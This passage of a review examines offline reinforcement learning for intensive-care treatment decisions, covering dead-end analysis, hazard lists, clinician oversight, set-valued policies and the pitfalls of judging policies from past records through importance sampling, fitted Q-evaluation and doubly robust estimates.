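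Limits can also fail when a method divides doses into bins. In the *IntelliLung* study of ventilation, Yousuf and colleagues adapted IQL and EDAC to choose both continuous settings, such as the volume of a breath, and discrete ones, such as the mode of ventilation, without binning. They argue that binning itself introduces a distribution shift. Suppose clinicians nearly always set the breath volume at 6 or 8 ml per kilogram, and one bin covers the whole range from 6 to 8. The bin is very well supported by the data, but if the software converts it back to its midpoint, the patient receives 7 ml per kilogram, which hardly anyone in the records received. Here the change is probably harmless, but with several settings at once, the converted combination may be one that no clinician ever used. A guardian should therefore check the exact settings that reach the ventilator.

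### Treatments that lead to death

Some researchers look for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Under their rule of *treatment security*, the probability that a policy avoids a treatment should be at least as high as the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end. If a high vasopressor dose leads to one 70% of the time, the policy can choose that dose at most 30% of the time.

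Q-values can express this risk if the reward is −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The Q-value of a treatment is then minus the probability that the patient dies even with the best available treatment afterward. A value of −1 means death is certain, and a value of −0.2 means the best later treatment could still save 80% of patients.

This approach suits medical records in one respect, because they contain many deaths and so offer more evidence about which treatments precede death than about untried cures. Fatemi and colleagues trained three neural networks, one to construct patient states, one to discover dead-ends and one to confirm them. They report dead-ends among real septic patients, and differences between the treatments their method classified as secure and those clinicians gave.

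However, records can test the condition "whatever treatment follows" only for treatments that clinicians tried. A state may look hopeless because nobody gave the treatment that would have worked. Unrecorded end-of-life decisions can also make a state look hopeless. If clinicians and families usually stop life-prolonging treatment when patients reach a certain state, nearly all of those patients will die, and treatment will look futile in the records.

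Confounding can also attribute harm to the wrong treatment, since the sickest patients receive the most vasopressor. The estimate may still be useful as a warning that a patient is in danger, but it could do harm as advice against the drug, which needs much stronger causal evidence. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies dead-ends to drugs that can damage the kidneys. It both warns clinicians when a patient's state crosses a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs based on their estimated values.

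### Starting from the hazards

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries usually begin by listing what could go wrong. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician. They defined four clinical hazards in early sepsis treatment, then counted how often the system and the clinicians in MIMIC-III chose hazardous treatments. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices in three of the four scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a reward changed to discourage hazardous choices, and it made fewer of them without losing estimated performance.

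An intensive-care doctor can read a list of four hazards and object to it, but can hardly do the same with a boundary in 15 dimensions. Yan and colleagues name the guardian's lack of interpretability as a barrier to clinicians' trust. A hazard list can also flag dangerous treatment that a guardian would accept because it was common in the records.

The comparison with clinicians is less secure. A doctor whose choice looks hazardous may have been responding to something missing from the chart, such as a patient's wish to limit treatment. The AI Clinician's recommendations also did not affect the patients' care. Festor and colleagues counted the hazardous ones in states that the clinicians' treatment had produced, so the count cannot show how often hazards would arise after clinicians had followed the system's advice for a day.

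## How can clinicians guide or overrule the policy?

Clinical judgement can shape a policy through its reward, as it did when Festor and colleagues changed the AI Clinician's reward to discourage hazardous choices. Doctors can also give input during training, inspect the finished policy, and accept or reject its recommendations at the bedside. Doctors at the bedside know the patient being treated, unlike those who help set the reward, but they may have only minutes to decide instead of months.

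### Rewards from clinicians' preferences

Most of the policies described so far aim at survival, which is easy to measure but omits much of what doctors and patients care about. Two ventilator settings may offer the same chance of survival while one of them requires heavier sedation. Few doctors could say how many points an hour of heavy sedation should cost, but many could compare two patients' courses and say which went better. *Preference learning* derives a reward from such comparisons. A common model is

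P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_A − G_B)))

where G_A and G_B are the returns of the two courses. The program adjusts the reward until the model's probabilities match the doctors' answers. Suppose 75% of intensivists prefer course A, which had two fewer hours of heavy sedation and was otherwise the same. The returns must then differ by ln 3, about 1.1, so each hour of heavy sedation costs about 0.55. An offline method can train on this reward as on any other.

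If the intensivists split evenly, the model gives both courses the same return, whether they all saw little difference or formed two camps with strong opposite views. Their answers also depend on what they believe about treatment. If they share a mistaken belief that more oxygen is always better, the learned reward will favour more oxygen. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies which comparisons to request, which matters because each one takes experts' time.

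Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from clinicians' recorded decisions instead of asking them questions. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used this approach because medical records usually contain no explicit information about the reward. Like constraints inferred from past decisions, an inferred reward can incorporate clinicians' harmful habits.

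### VentPilot and the meaning of agreement

VentPilot is a system that learned ventilator settings from recorded treatment and incorporated intensivists' preferences. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. The team used data from 3,002 adults to develop the system, 283 in Seoul to validate it internally and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic to validate it externally, according to *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods.

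In the main clinical result, patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations had more ventilator-free days, usually defined as days alive and off the ventilator out of the first 28. The difference was 5.0 days in Seoul and 3.1 at Mayo Clinic, which is large for intensive care. But VentPilot guided none of these patients' treatment, so the comparison shows only that agreement with its recommendations was associated with better outcomes.

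An invented example shows how this could happen with a useless system. Suppose half of the patients are easy to ventilate and have 20 ventilator-free days whatever the settings, while the other half are difficult to ventilate and have 10, also whatever the settings. Doctors' settings closely match the recommendations for 75% of the easy patients but only 25% of the difficult ones, who need unusual settings. Three quarters of the close-agreement group are then easy patients, so that group averages 17.5 ventilator-free days, while the other group averages 12.5. Close agreement is associated with 5.0 extra days, although following the recommendations would not help any of the patients.

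The VentPilot team weighted its comparison, which can correct for recorded differences between patients. Weighting would remove the false benefit in the example if the chart fully captured who was difficult to ventilate, but some would remain if the chart captured it only partly. Nonalgorithmic notes that a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the dataset recorded poorly. A separate fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over clinicians, but it measures the study's own reward and is not the source of the extra days.

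Other studies have found the same pattern. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* reported that patients waking from general anaesthesia had worse outcomes the further their doctors' ventilation diverged from the model's. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* found that patients whose prescriptions agreed with its policy were more often in remission, but warned that agreement may be a marker of better-managed patients. The VentPilot team calls for further clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

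### Learning from imperfect decisions

A program that imitates clinicians also copies their mistakes. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each state has a standard treatment, which clinicians give with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise they pick at random from all the options, including the standard one. With 25 dose combinations and ε = 0.2, the standard treatment makes up 80.8% of decisions and each alternative 0.8%. Choosing the most common treatment in each state removes these random mistakes but keeps any mistake that most clinicians share.

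To correct shared mistakes, the policy has to depart from the majority. The method allows this only when the records give strong evidence for another treatment. It works backwards from the last decision, and at each state it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many versions of the patient model, all plausible given the records. The versions differ widely about treatments that few patients received.
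2. In half of the versions, it finds the treatment that most often has the highest Q-value.
3. In the other half, it counts how often that treatment is no better than the clinicians' usual one. If the share is below a chosen level α, the policy adopts the new treatment. Otherwise it keeps standard care.

All five patients given the high vasopressor dose survived. If every survival rate was equally likely before the data came in, there is still about a 26% probability that the high dose is no better than the low dose. The policy therefore keeps the low dose at α = 0.05 but would switch to the high dose at α = 0.3. At α = 0.05, 13 survivors out of 13 would be enough for a switch.

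Unlike CQL's penalty, this test accounts for how many patients received a treatment, so the high dose would pass if it had a good record in 1,000 patients. Sonabend-W and colleagues also argue that their α is easier to interpret than a setting such as BCQ's cutoff, because it is the amount of doubt the user will accept before departing from standard care.

However, the test would give the same confidence if clinicians had reserved the high dose for sturdier patients. The assumption that clinicians depart from standard care only through random slips rules this out by definition, since each departure would then be a small randomised experiment. In a hospital, clinicians usually have a reason for departing from standard care, and the chart often omits it. Splitting the model versions into two halves does not correct for these missing reasons or for patients who survived by chance, because both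 halves come from the same patients.

### Inspecting the finished policy

Doctors can also examine a policy after training, before it affects any patient. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) made probably the most detailed attempt so far in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They trained policies to set two ventilator controls, PEEP and the share of oxygen, every hour, using records of 1,118 covid-19 admissions from a database of 25 Dutch intensive-care units. They used a variant of the double deep Q-network, without a conservative penalty.

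Instead, Roggeveen and colleagues filtered the policy's recommendations after training. Each control is divided into a few bands, and their "king-knight" filter lets the policy move only to a neighbouring band. From a PEEP of 6–10, for example, it may recommend 10–14 but nothing higher. The filter also restricts when the policy may recommend stopping ventilation. They acknowledge that a patient who suddenly deteriorates may need a larger jump than the filtered policy can recommend. Moving from the lowest PEEP band to the highest would take three hourly recommendations.

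The team trained 69,120 models with different settings and evaluated each with and without the filter, which gave 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 did well in a first evaluation on past records. The reward combined short-term gas exchange with longer-term outcomes such as death and length of stay, and nobody knew the right balance between the two. The team therefore evaluated these policies again under the five other balances it had used in training. Only 9,635 still did well, and the other 44% had looked good only under a particular balance.

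The team chose 100 of the surviving models for clinical inspection. One model ranked in the top tenth and had only positive results in both rounds of evaluation, but it consistently assigned low values to the combination of PEEP 10–14 and 80–100% oxygen. A policy based on this model would seldom recommend that combination, although its other recommendations looked reasonable. Roggeveen and colleagues write that this bias, which neither round had exposed, could disqualify the model from clinical use.

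They also propose a measure called delta-Q, which is the Q-value of the policy's treatment minus the Q-value of the doctor's. A sudden change in delta-Q would prompt doctors to reassess the patient, but they can't tell from it whether the policy or the doctor is right. An unfiltered policy always picks the treatment with the highest Q-value, so its delta-Q can never be negative, and every disagreement counts against the doctor. In the vasopressor example, ordinary Q-learning values the high dose at 1.00 and the low dose at 0.80, so each decision to give the low dose would have a delta-Q of 0.20, even if the high dose actually saved only 60% of patients.

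The team concedes that this kind of inspection depends on expertise and takes a lot of work. It also works best on errors that doctors recognise as odd, so a policy that repeated a common but harmful habit would probably pass.

### Offering several treatments

When a policy recommends a single dose, the doctor can only accept or reject it. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed *set-valued policies*, which offer every treatment whose expected result is close to the best. The doctor then chooses among them, considering factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

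"Close" has a precise meaning. With V*(s) for the value of state s under the best policy and ζ for the accepted loss, the policy offers

π(s) = { a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s) }

Q^π(s, a) is the value of treatment a if the doctor chooses the worst treatment on offer at every later step. This pessimistic assumption is necessary because small losses add up, as an invented example shows. A doctor first gives half a litre or one litre of fluid, then a low, medium or high vasopressor dose. The table gives the estimated survival for each sequence.

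| Fluid | Low dose next | Medium dose next | High dose next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a litre | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| One litre | 78% | 75% | 60% |

With ζ = 0.05, the cutoff after half a litre is 0.95 × 80 = 76%, so the policy offers the low and medium doses, the worse of which gives 77%. After one litre, the cutoff is 0.95 × 78 = 74.1%, and the policy offers the same two doses, the worse of which gives 75%. At the fluid decision, the best possible result is 80%, so the cutoff is 76%. The worst case is above this cutoff for half a litre (77%) but below it for one litre (75%). The policy therefore offers only half a litre, followed by a choice between the low and medium vasopressor doses. A doctor who worries that the drug will disturb the patient's heart rhythm can pick the low dose, and one who is alarmed by the blood pressure can pick the medium dose.

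A simpler method would assume that the best possible treatment follows each choice. It would offer one litre because the best result after that choice, 78%, is above the 76% cutoff. The doctor could then choose the medium dose, which is also on offer, and the patient would end at 75%, outside the promised margin. Over 18 steps, a 5% loss at each could reduce the value to about 40% of the best achievable.

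Tang and colleagues define the margin as a percentage because a fixed margin would be most dangerous for the sickest patients. If a patient has a 10% chance of survival, a fixed margin of five percentage points could halve that chance, whereas a 5% relative margin could lower it only to 9.5%.

They tested the method on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with a design close to the AI Clinician's. With ζ = 0.05, the set-valued policy offered more than one treatment in half of the states. Two estimates from past records suggest that offering this choice lowered the policy's value by about 8% and 3%, compared with always choosing the best treatment, though these estimates may not be reliable.

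Sicker patients had fewer options on average. The team suggests that treatment choice affects the outcome less when a patient is stable. The reward scale may also contribute. Survival earned +100 and death −100, so ignoring discounting, a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, and a 5% loss of value corresponds to 2.25 percentage points of survival. A 60% chance has a value of only 20, and a 5% loss corresponds to half a point. Below 50%, the value is negative and the definition no longer works, so the program reverted to its ordinary update, which assumes the best next treatment. With rewards of 1 and 0, a 5% loss at a 60% chance of survival would correspond to three points.

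Strangely, the policy often rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equal to no treatment. Tang and colleagues, who include a critical care physician, suggest that these patients may be so ill that the outcome is similar either way. But the records contain few such patients left untreated, as Gottesman and colleagues found for the same kind of data, and confounding could produce the same pattern. If a list presents these two options as equals, noticing the problem is left entirely to the doctor.

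A list also doesn't protect against extrapolation error. In the vasopressor example, the high dose has an estimated survival rate of 100%, so the cutoff is 95% and the list contains only the high dose. The team kept the AI Clinician's minimum of five records per treatment, which the high dose just meets. A list could also wrongly leave out the medium dose. If the high dose were excluded, the medium dose's estimated survival rate of 74% would fall just short of the 76% cutoff, but its plausible range runs from 64% to 82%. Narrowing that range to four points either side would take more than 400 patients on the medium dose instead of 95.

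### When the policy should abstain

A policy can decline to make a recommendation if the records contain too few similar patients. In their review of heart pumps, Li and colleagues recommend abstaining outside the support of the behaviour policy. They take the idea from the general literature on offline learning and note that nobody has tested it for these devices.

PROP-RL deferred to clinicians when the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference to survival, while the expert-supervised method keeps standard care when the evidence for a change is weak. A bedside display should distinguish these cases, because a blank recommendation could mean either that both treatments are acceptable or that there is no data on similar patients, and only the first should reassure a clinician.

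Abstention also has a practical drawback. If a policy abstained at random on 5% of decisions, about 60% of patients with 18 decisions would have at least one abstention. In practice, abstentions would cluster among unusual patients, for whom a doctor might most want help. The doctor would then treat the patient without the system, which is no worse than current practice if the display makes the abstention clear.

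When a doctor takes over or overrules the advice, the policy's earlier Q-values no longer apply, because they estimate outcomes if the policy chooses all later treatments. In the fluid example, a doctor who accepts half a litre but then gives the high vasopressor dose leaves the patient with a 70% chance of survival, well outside the margin. Hospitals would use a mixture of the learned policy and standard care, to which an estimate for the learned policy alone does not apply.

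A program can try to reduce such disagreements by learning from them. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ventilator adviser built from large language models rather than offline reinforcement learning. The program checks each proposal against fixed safety rules and shows it to the doctor. If the doctor rejects it, the program uses the stated reason to revise the faulty part of the plan. After each accepted proposal, it updates a profile of that doctor's preferences, which covers 12 kinds, such as small steps over bold ones or lung protection over comfort. The update uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns from immediate feedback without planning ahead.

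Experts reviewed 100 decision cycles from past records and rated the system 4.11 out of 5 overall with GPT-5.2 as the language model, compared with 3.89 without the preference profile. One doctor's rejections also tended to fall over 100 cycles. These ratings and rejections measure acceptance, and a doctor's approval becomes a weaker independent check as a program fits its proposals more closely to that doctor's habits. Each cycle took about five minutes on a local graphics card with smaller models.

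### Does a clinician in the loop make a policy safe?

Having a doctor make the final decision, a safeguard developers often cite, does protect patients, but how much depends on which errors the doctor can catch. Suppose 5% of a policy's recommendations are harmful and doctors reject 80% of those. If errors occur independently over 18 decisions, the share of patients who receive at least one harmful treatment falls from 60% to 17%. But if the policy learned its errors from a habit in the records that the doctors share, they might reject only 20%, and the share would fall only to 52%.

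A doctor's rejection of a recommendation is less informative when experts disagree about the right treatment. Roggeveen and colleagues chose PEEP and oxygen partly because there is no consensus on the best values. In such cases, one doctor may reject what another would accept, so the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty, as it already does without software. A doctor's approval is therefore weak evidence of safety for the decisions where a policy might help most.

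Doctors also need time to review the policy's recommendations. Hourly recommendations for 12 ventilated patients would total 288 a day, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 9.6 hours. O'Donoghue, D'Couto and colleagues write that intensive care staff already receive so much data that it causes cognitive overload. Experiments are needed to test whether busy doctors detect bad advice.

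Clinicians also need information. A doctor can easily correct a policy that, like OGSRL, doesn't take blood pressure as an input, because the pressure is on the monitor. A harmful sequence of recommendations is harder to spot. In the earlier example of six litres in a day, each recommendation is for one ordinary litre. A doctor who comes on shift at the fifth step may see nothing wrong unless the display also shows the running total and what the policy would recommend next.

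Supporters of clinical oversight can reply that these problems call for narrower systems. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that designers have hindered adoption by imagining AI as an autonomous decision-maker, and propose tools that relieve doctors of specific mental burdens. PROP-RL comes close to this because its recommendations differ from most clinicians' choices in only two states. A committee could look for reasons doctors withheld the diuretic in those states and reject either recommendation before it reached a patient.

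The policy can also be simple enough for clinicians to read. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) reports that a decision tree, which reaches each recommendation through a series of explicit questions about the patient, performed comparably to deep reinforcement learning on MIMIC-III data. If that result holds up, choosing a readable policy may sacrifice little performance.

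The reply seems right for choices of this kind, although a readable rule can still be wrong. A branch that recommends less vasopressor for patients with low blood pressure might only reflect that the sickest patients received the most. But a doctor can see that branch, recognise the likely confounding and remove it. If a neural network made the same error, the doctor would see only an unexplained dose for each patient.

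## Can a policy be judged from past records alone?

Doctors can remove a bad branch from a decision tree, but they cannot tell from reading the tree how many patients would survive if it guided their treatment. Most of the benefits that developers claim, from the AI Clinician's value of 84.5 to OGSRL's mortality of 1.38%, are estimates from the records of patients whose treatments were chosen by clinicians, not by the policy. This method is called off-policy evaluation.

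*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) points out that judging a policy from past records requires the same assumptions as drawing any other causal conclusion from them. *Positivity* means that, for every kind of patient, clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy would give. *Exchangeability* means that patients with the same recorded state had the same prospects before treatment, whichever treatment they went on to receive. *Consistency* means that a recorded dose had the same effect as it would have had if the policy had ordered it. Nobody can verify exchangeability or consistency from the data.

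### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have. The weight of patient i is

w_i = Π π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t)

where Π multiplies over all the patient's decisions, π is the policy under evaluation and β is the estimated behaviour policy. With G_i for the patient's return and N for the number of patients, the estimated value is

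V_IS = (1/N) Σ w_i G_i

State X has 1,000 vasopressor decisions. To evaluate a policy that always gives the medium dose, importance sampling assigns a weight of 1/0.095, or 10.5, to each of the 95 patients who received that dose and a weight of zero to everyone else. Seventy of the 95 survived, so the estimated survival rate is 10.5 × 70 / 1,000, or 74%. For a policy that always gives the high dose, the five patients who received it each have a weight of 200. All five happened to survive, so importance sampling repeats the original error and estimates 100% survival.

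The warning comes from the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size is 95 for the medium-dose policy and 5 for the high-dose policy. But a policy can have a fairly large effective sample size even when its estimated advantage comes from very few patients. Suppose a policy gives the low dose 90% of the time and the high dose 10% of the time. Its effective sample size is 345, and its estimated survival is 82%, compared with 79.5% in the records. The whole gain comes from the same five high-dose patients. If the high dose actually saves 60% of patients, the policy's true survival is 78%, which is worse than standard care. Evaluators therefore need to count the patients whose records support each departure from standard care, as well as those whose records support the policy as a whole.

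### Matching 18 decisions in a row

Most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state, so a patient's weight falls to zero if the clinician chose differently even once. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time, independently at each step, the chance that a patient's treatments match the policy's at all 18 steps is 0.5¹⁸, or one in 262,144.

| Agreement at each step | Expected full matches among 20,000 patients |
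|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 360 |
| 90% | 3,002 |
| 95% | 7,944 |

Importance sampling is still correct on average at 50% agreement, but its estimate from a single dataset is unreliable. If true survival under the policy is 80%, about 94% of such datasets would contain no matching survivor and would give an estimate of 0%. Most of the others would contain one, with a weight of 262,144, and would give an estimate of 1,311%.

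*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σ w_i G_i / Σ w_i

The estimate now stays within the range of recorded returns, but if only one patient matches, it equals that patient's outcome. This method gives less extreme results but introduces some bias, which shrinks as the data grow. Both versions also need an accurate estimate of the behaviour policy. If a model estimates each probability as 0.45 when it is really 0.5, the unnormalised weight of a patient who matches 18 times is almost seven times too large.

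Patients' stays vary in length, and a policy is more likely to match the clinicians' treatment throughout a short stay. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 test patients and found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero. With 25 patients and survival near 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 percentage points either way. These patients are also not typical, since their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 in the full data. Even for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

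Researchers can reduce the problem by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with blood sugar control, where rewards arrive throughout treatment, but does little when the only reward is survival at the end.

Evaluation is therefore most precise for policies close to standard care. A minimum effective sample size, like the one Lee and colleagues set for their diuretic policy, will exclude a policy if clinicians rarely acted as it recommends, whether it is better or worse than standard care. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit and advise researchers to study policies similar to what physicians already do. They also suggest policies that assign some probability to each of several treatments, because more patients' records then contribute to the estimate and doctors can choose among the options.

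### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches. It trains a new Q-function for a fixed policy by minimising a loss that *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives as

L = E[ (Q(s, a) − r − γ Q′(s′, π(s′)))² ]

Q′ is a copy of the network used to calculate the target. Unlike in Q-learning, the formula takes no maximum, because the policy already determines the next treatment. The policy's value is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over patients' first states.

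The method uses every recorded step, including steps from patients whose later treatment differed from the policy's. It also needs no estimate of the behaviour policy, and *Insulin4RL* adopted it partly because that policy was unknown and complex. However, it assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, that the network can represent the true values, and that the records cover the policy's treatments. If no patient received three litres of fluid, the second network has to extrapolate, as the first one did. Because the method uses no weights, this extrapolation can't be detected from an effective sample size. Binning the records can also make the method's estimates inaccurate.

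Fitted Q-evaluation is still much more reliable than the Q-values that produced the policy. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two methods on 44,894 patients from a South Korean stroke registry. Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q-evaluation did. Rhee also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while direct Q-values stayed below 0.3. But a method that ranks policies well can still overestimate their values, and the top-ranked policy may be worse than standard care.

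### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give a one-step version, which each patient contributes to the average:

V_DR = V̂(s) + [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · (r − R̂(s, a))

R̂ is the predicted reward for the recorded treatment and V̂ is the predicted value under the policy. Suppose a model predicts 70% survival on the medium dose, or 66.5 survivors among the 95 patients, but 70 survived. Weighting the 3.5 extra survivors by 10.5 each and averaging over 1,000 patients adds 3.7 points, which brings the estimate to 73.7%, the recorded rate. If the model had been right, its errors would have averaged out to zero, and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The method can therefore tolerate errors in either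 the model or the weights, but not in both. For a sequence of decisions, the calculation applies the same correction at each step, starting with the last.

Double robustness does not protect against small samples or unrecorded confounding. Suppose the model correctly predicts 60% survival on the high dose. That implies three survivors among five patients, but all five lived, so the correction is 200 × 2 / 1,000, or 40 points, and the estimate returns to 100%. Researchers often cap the weights, which they call clipping. A cap of 20 would give 64%, much closer to the truth, but only because the model was right. If the model had predicted 100%, the estimate would be 100% with or without the cap.

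*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) combines these methods, reporting a clipped doubly robust estimate, a check without clipping, and a fitted Q-evaluation estimate. It sensibly uses no test outcomes in its behaviour model and keeps its fitted Q-evaluation models separate from the network that helped select treatments. But both kinds of estimate use the same treatment probabilities and patients, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies.

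*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) extends the comparison to four estimates, including one from a simulated patient model. For the weights, it mixes 5% random treatment into the estimated behaviour policy. With 25 treatments, this would give each one a probability of at least 0.2%, even if nobody received it, and limit the weight at any step to 500.

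When researchers apply several evaluation methods, they often find that past records can establish little about how good a policy is. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* uses both weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation to compare imitation of clinicians, CQL and BCQ, and finds widely varying estimates with overlapping confidence intervals. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results changed substantially with the evaluation metric and the definition of the treatment problem, and in some cases random policies beat the learned ones.

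### A value based on 80 decisions

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, show what these problems look like in a published comparison. Their method ranks clinicians' decisions from better to worse, infers a reward from the ranking and learns a policy from it. They used 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and kept a quarter for testing. These are the results for clinicians, three of the older methods and two versions of Smart Imitator:

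| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.36% |
| ACIL | 545 | 0.83 | 17.29% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.76% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.04% |
| Smart Imitator 1 | 733 | 19.66 | 12.15% |
| Smart Imitator 2 | 860 | 20.40 | 11.87% |

The effective sample size here is measured in treatment decisions, not patients. NFQ's is 80 decisions, which is 0.2% of those in the test set and about as many as six or seven average patients would supply. That is too few to conclude that NFQ treats patients better than the clinicians did, even though its value is higher (12.80 against 9.40). Perera and colleagues use NFQ as the closest competitor and report that Smart Imitator's value is 59% higher than NFQ's. Smart Imitator's effective sample size is 860 decisions, only 2.3% of the total, and the table gives no interval for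 any of the values.

The mortality column is even harder to accept. D3QN has a much lower value than clinicians but also a much lower estimated mortality. ACIL has the lowest value of all, yet its estimated mortality is also below the clinicians'. To estimate mortality, the team grouped patient courses by expected return and calculated the death rate in each group. Patients with good prospects die less often, but this does not show that the policy improved their prospects. The uncertainty reported for the second Smart Imitator, ±0.01 percentage points, is far too small to include sampling error, since even 860 independent patients would leave a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

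### Early critiques of the AI Clinician

Researchers knew about these dangers before the AI Clinician appeared. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), published their analysis earlier in 2018. Gottesman's group trained a policy similar to the AI Clinician's, using 750 patient clusters, and evaluated it on 50 random splits of the data.

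The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude on a scale from −100 to +100. A weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the clinicians. With weighted importance sampling and no model, this possible advantage disappeared, and the policy with the highest estimate was never to give fluid or vasopressors.

Past records can make a policy of never treating patients look better than clinicians' care. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 patients are mildly ill and 95% of them survive with or without treatment, while 100 are severely ill and 50% survive with treatment. Clinicians treat half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones. The only untreated patients in the records are mild cases, so the no-treatment policy's estimated survival is 95%, compared with 90.5% for clinicians. Untreated severe cases could lower that estimate, but the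 records contain none.

Gottesman and colleagues also used simple arithmetic to show that a learned patient model's estimate of a policy's value was impossibly high. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would have a value of about 51. The model's estimate was 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care after about seven steps on average.

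In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* that, by Rhee's count, identify seven pitfalls of evaluation, including poorly chosen estimators and too little analysis of confounding. That February, Jeter and colleagues posted a critique of the AI Clinician that examined the treatment it would have recommended for individual patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied in March. Both sides were arguing about estimates from past records.

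### Why agreement plots mislead

Many studies plot mortality against the difference between the recommended and the recorded dose. The curve is often V- or U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the two doses agree. Perera and colleagues write that an effective policy should produce this shape, and treat it as evidence in favour of Smart Imitator.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. This happens because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. Suppose mortality is 10% among patients who received no vasopressor, 20% among those on a moderate dose and 40% among those on a high dose. A policy that never gives the drug matches clinicians only for the untreated patients, so mortality is lowest where the doses match and rises as the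 gap between them grows. If this pattern were evidence of benefit, it would also support never giving vasopressors.

The way researchers divide doses into bins makes this worse. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in all but the top bin is close to zero on the scale of the plot. For most patients, the difference between the recommended dose and the dose they received is therefore almost the same as the dose they received, whatever the policy. These plots have the same flaw as VentPilot's extra ventilator-free days.

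### Do the weighted groups look alike?

Randomised trials produce groups that are similar before treatment. Importance weights should make the groups in past records similar on the recorded variables, and researchers can test whether they do. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. Severely ill patients then make up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group. After weighting, each treated severely ill patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mildly ill patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the treated group represents 100 of each. The same calculation balances the untreated group. Researchers commonly consider a variable balanced if the standardised difference between the groups is below 0.25.

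Spear and colleagues applied this test, called covariate balance, to the usual sepsis data with 18 steps and 25 dose combinations. They estimated the behaviour policy with a standard machine-learning method and checked whether weighting made patients with different treatment sequences more alike. On test data, weighting did so only for the first two steps. After that, the weighted groups differed more than the unweighted ones. Three decisions with 25 options each allow 15,625 sequences, so very few patients share one. When the team considered only the five fluid levels, balance improved for the first four steps.

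Spear and colleagues show that clipping and normalising the weights only appeared to solve the problem. Suppose every recorded treatment had a probability of 50% and the cap on weights is 100. After seven steps, each weight would be 128, so the cap would reduce them all to 100. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the test would compare the original groups. Adjustments that make a value estimate look stable can therefore hide the failure that the balance test is meant to detect.

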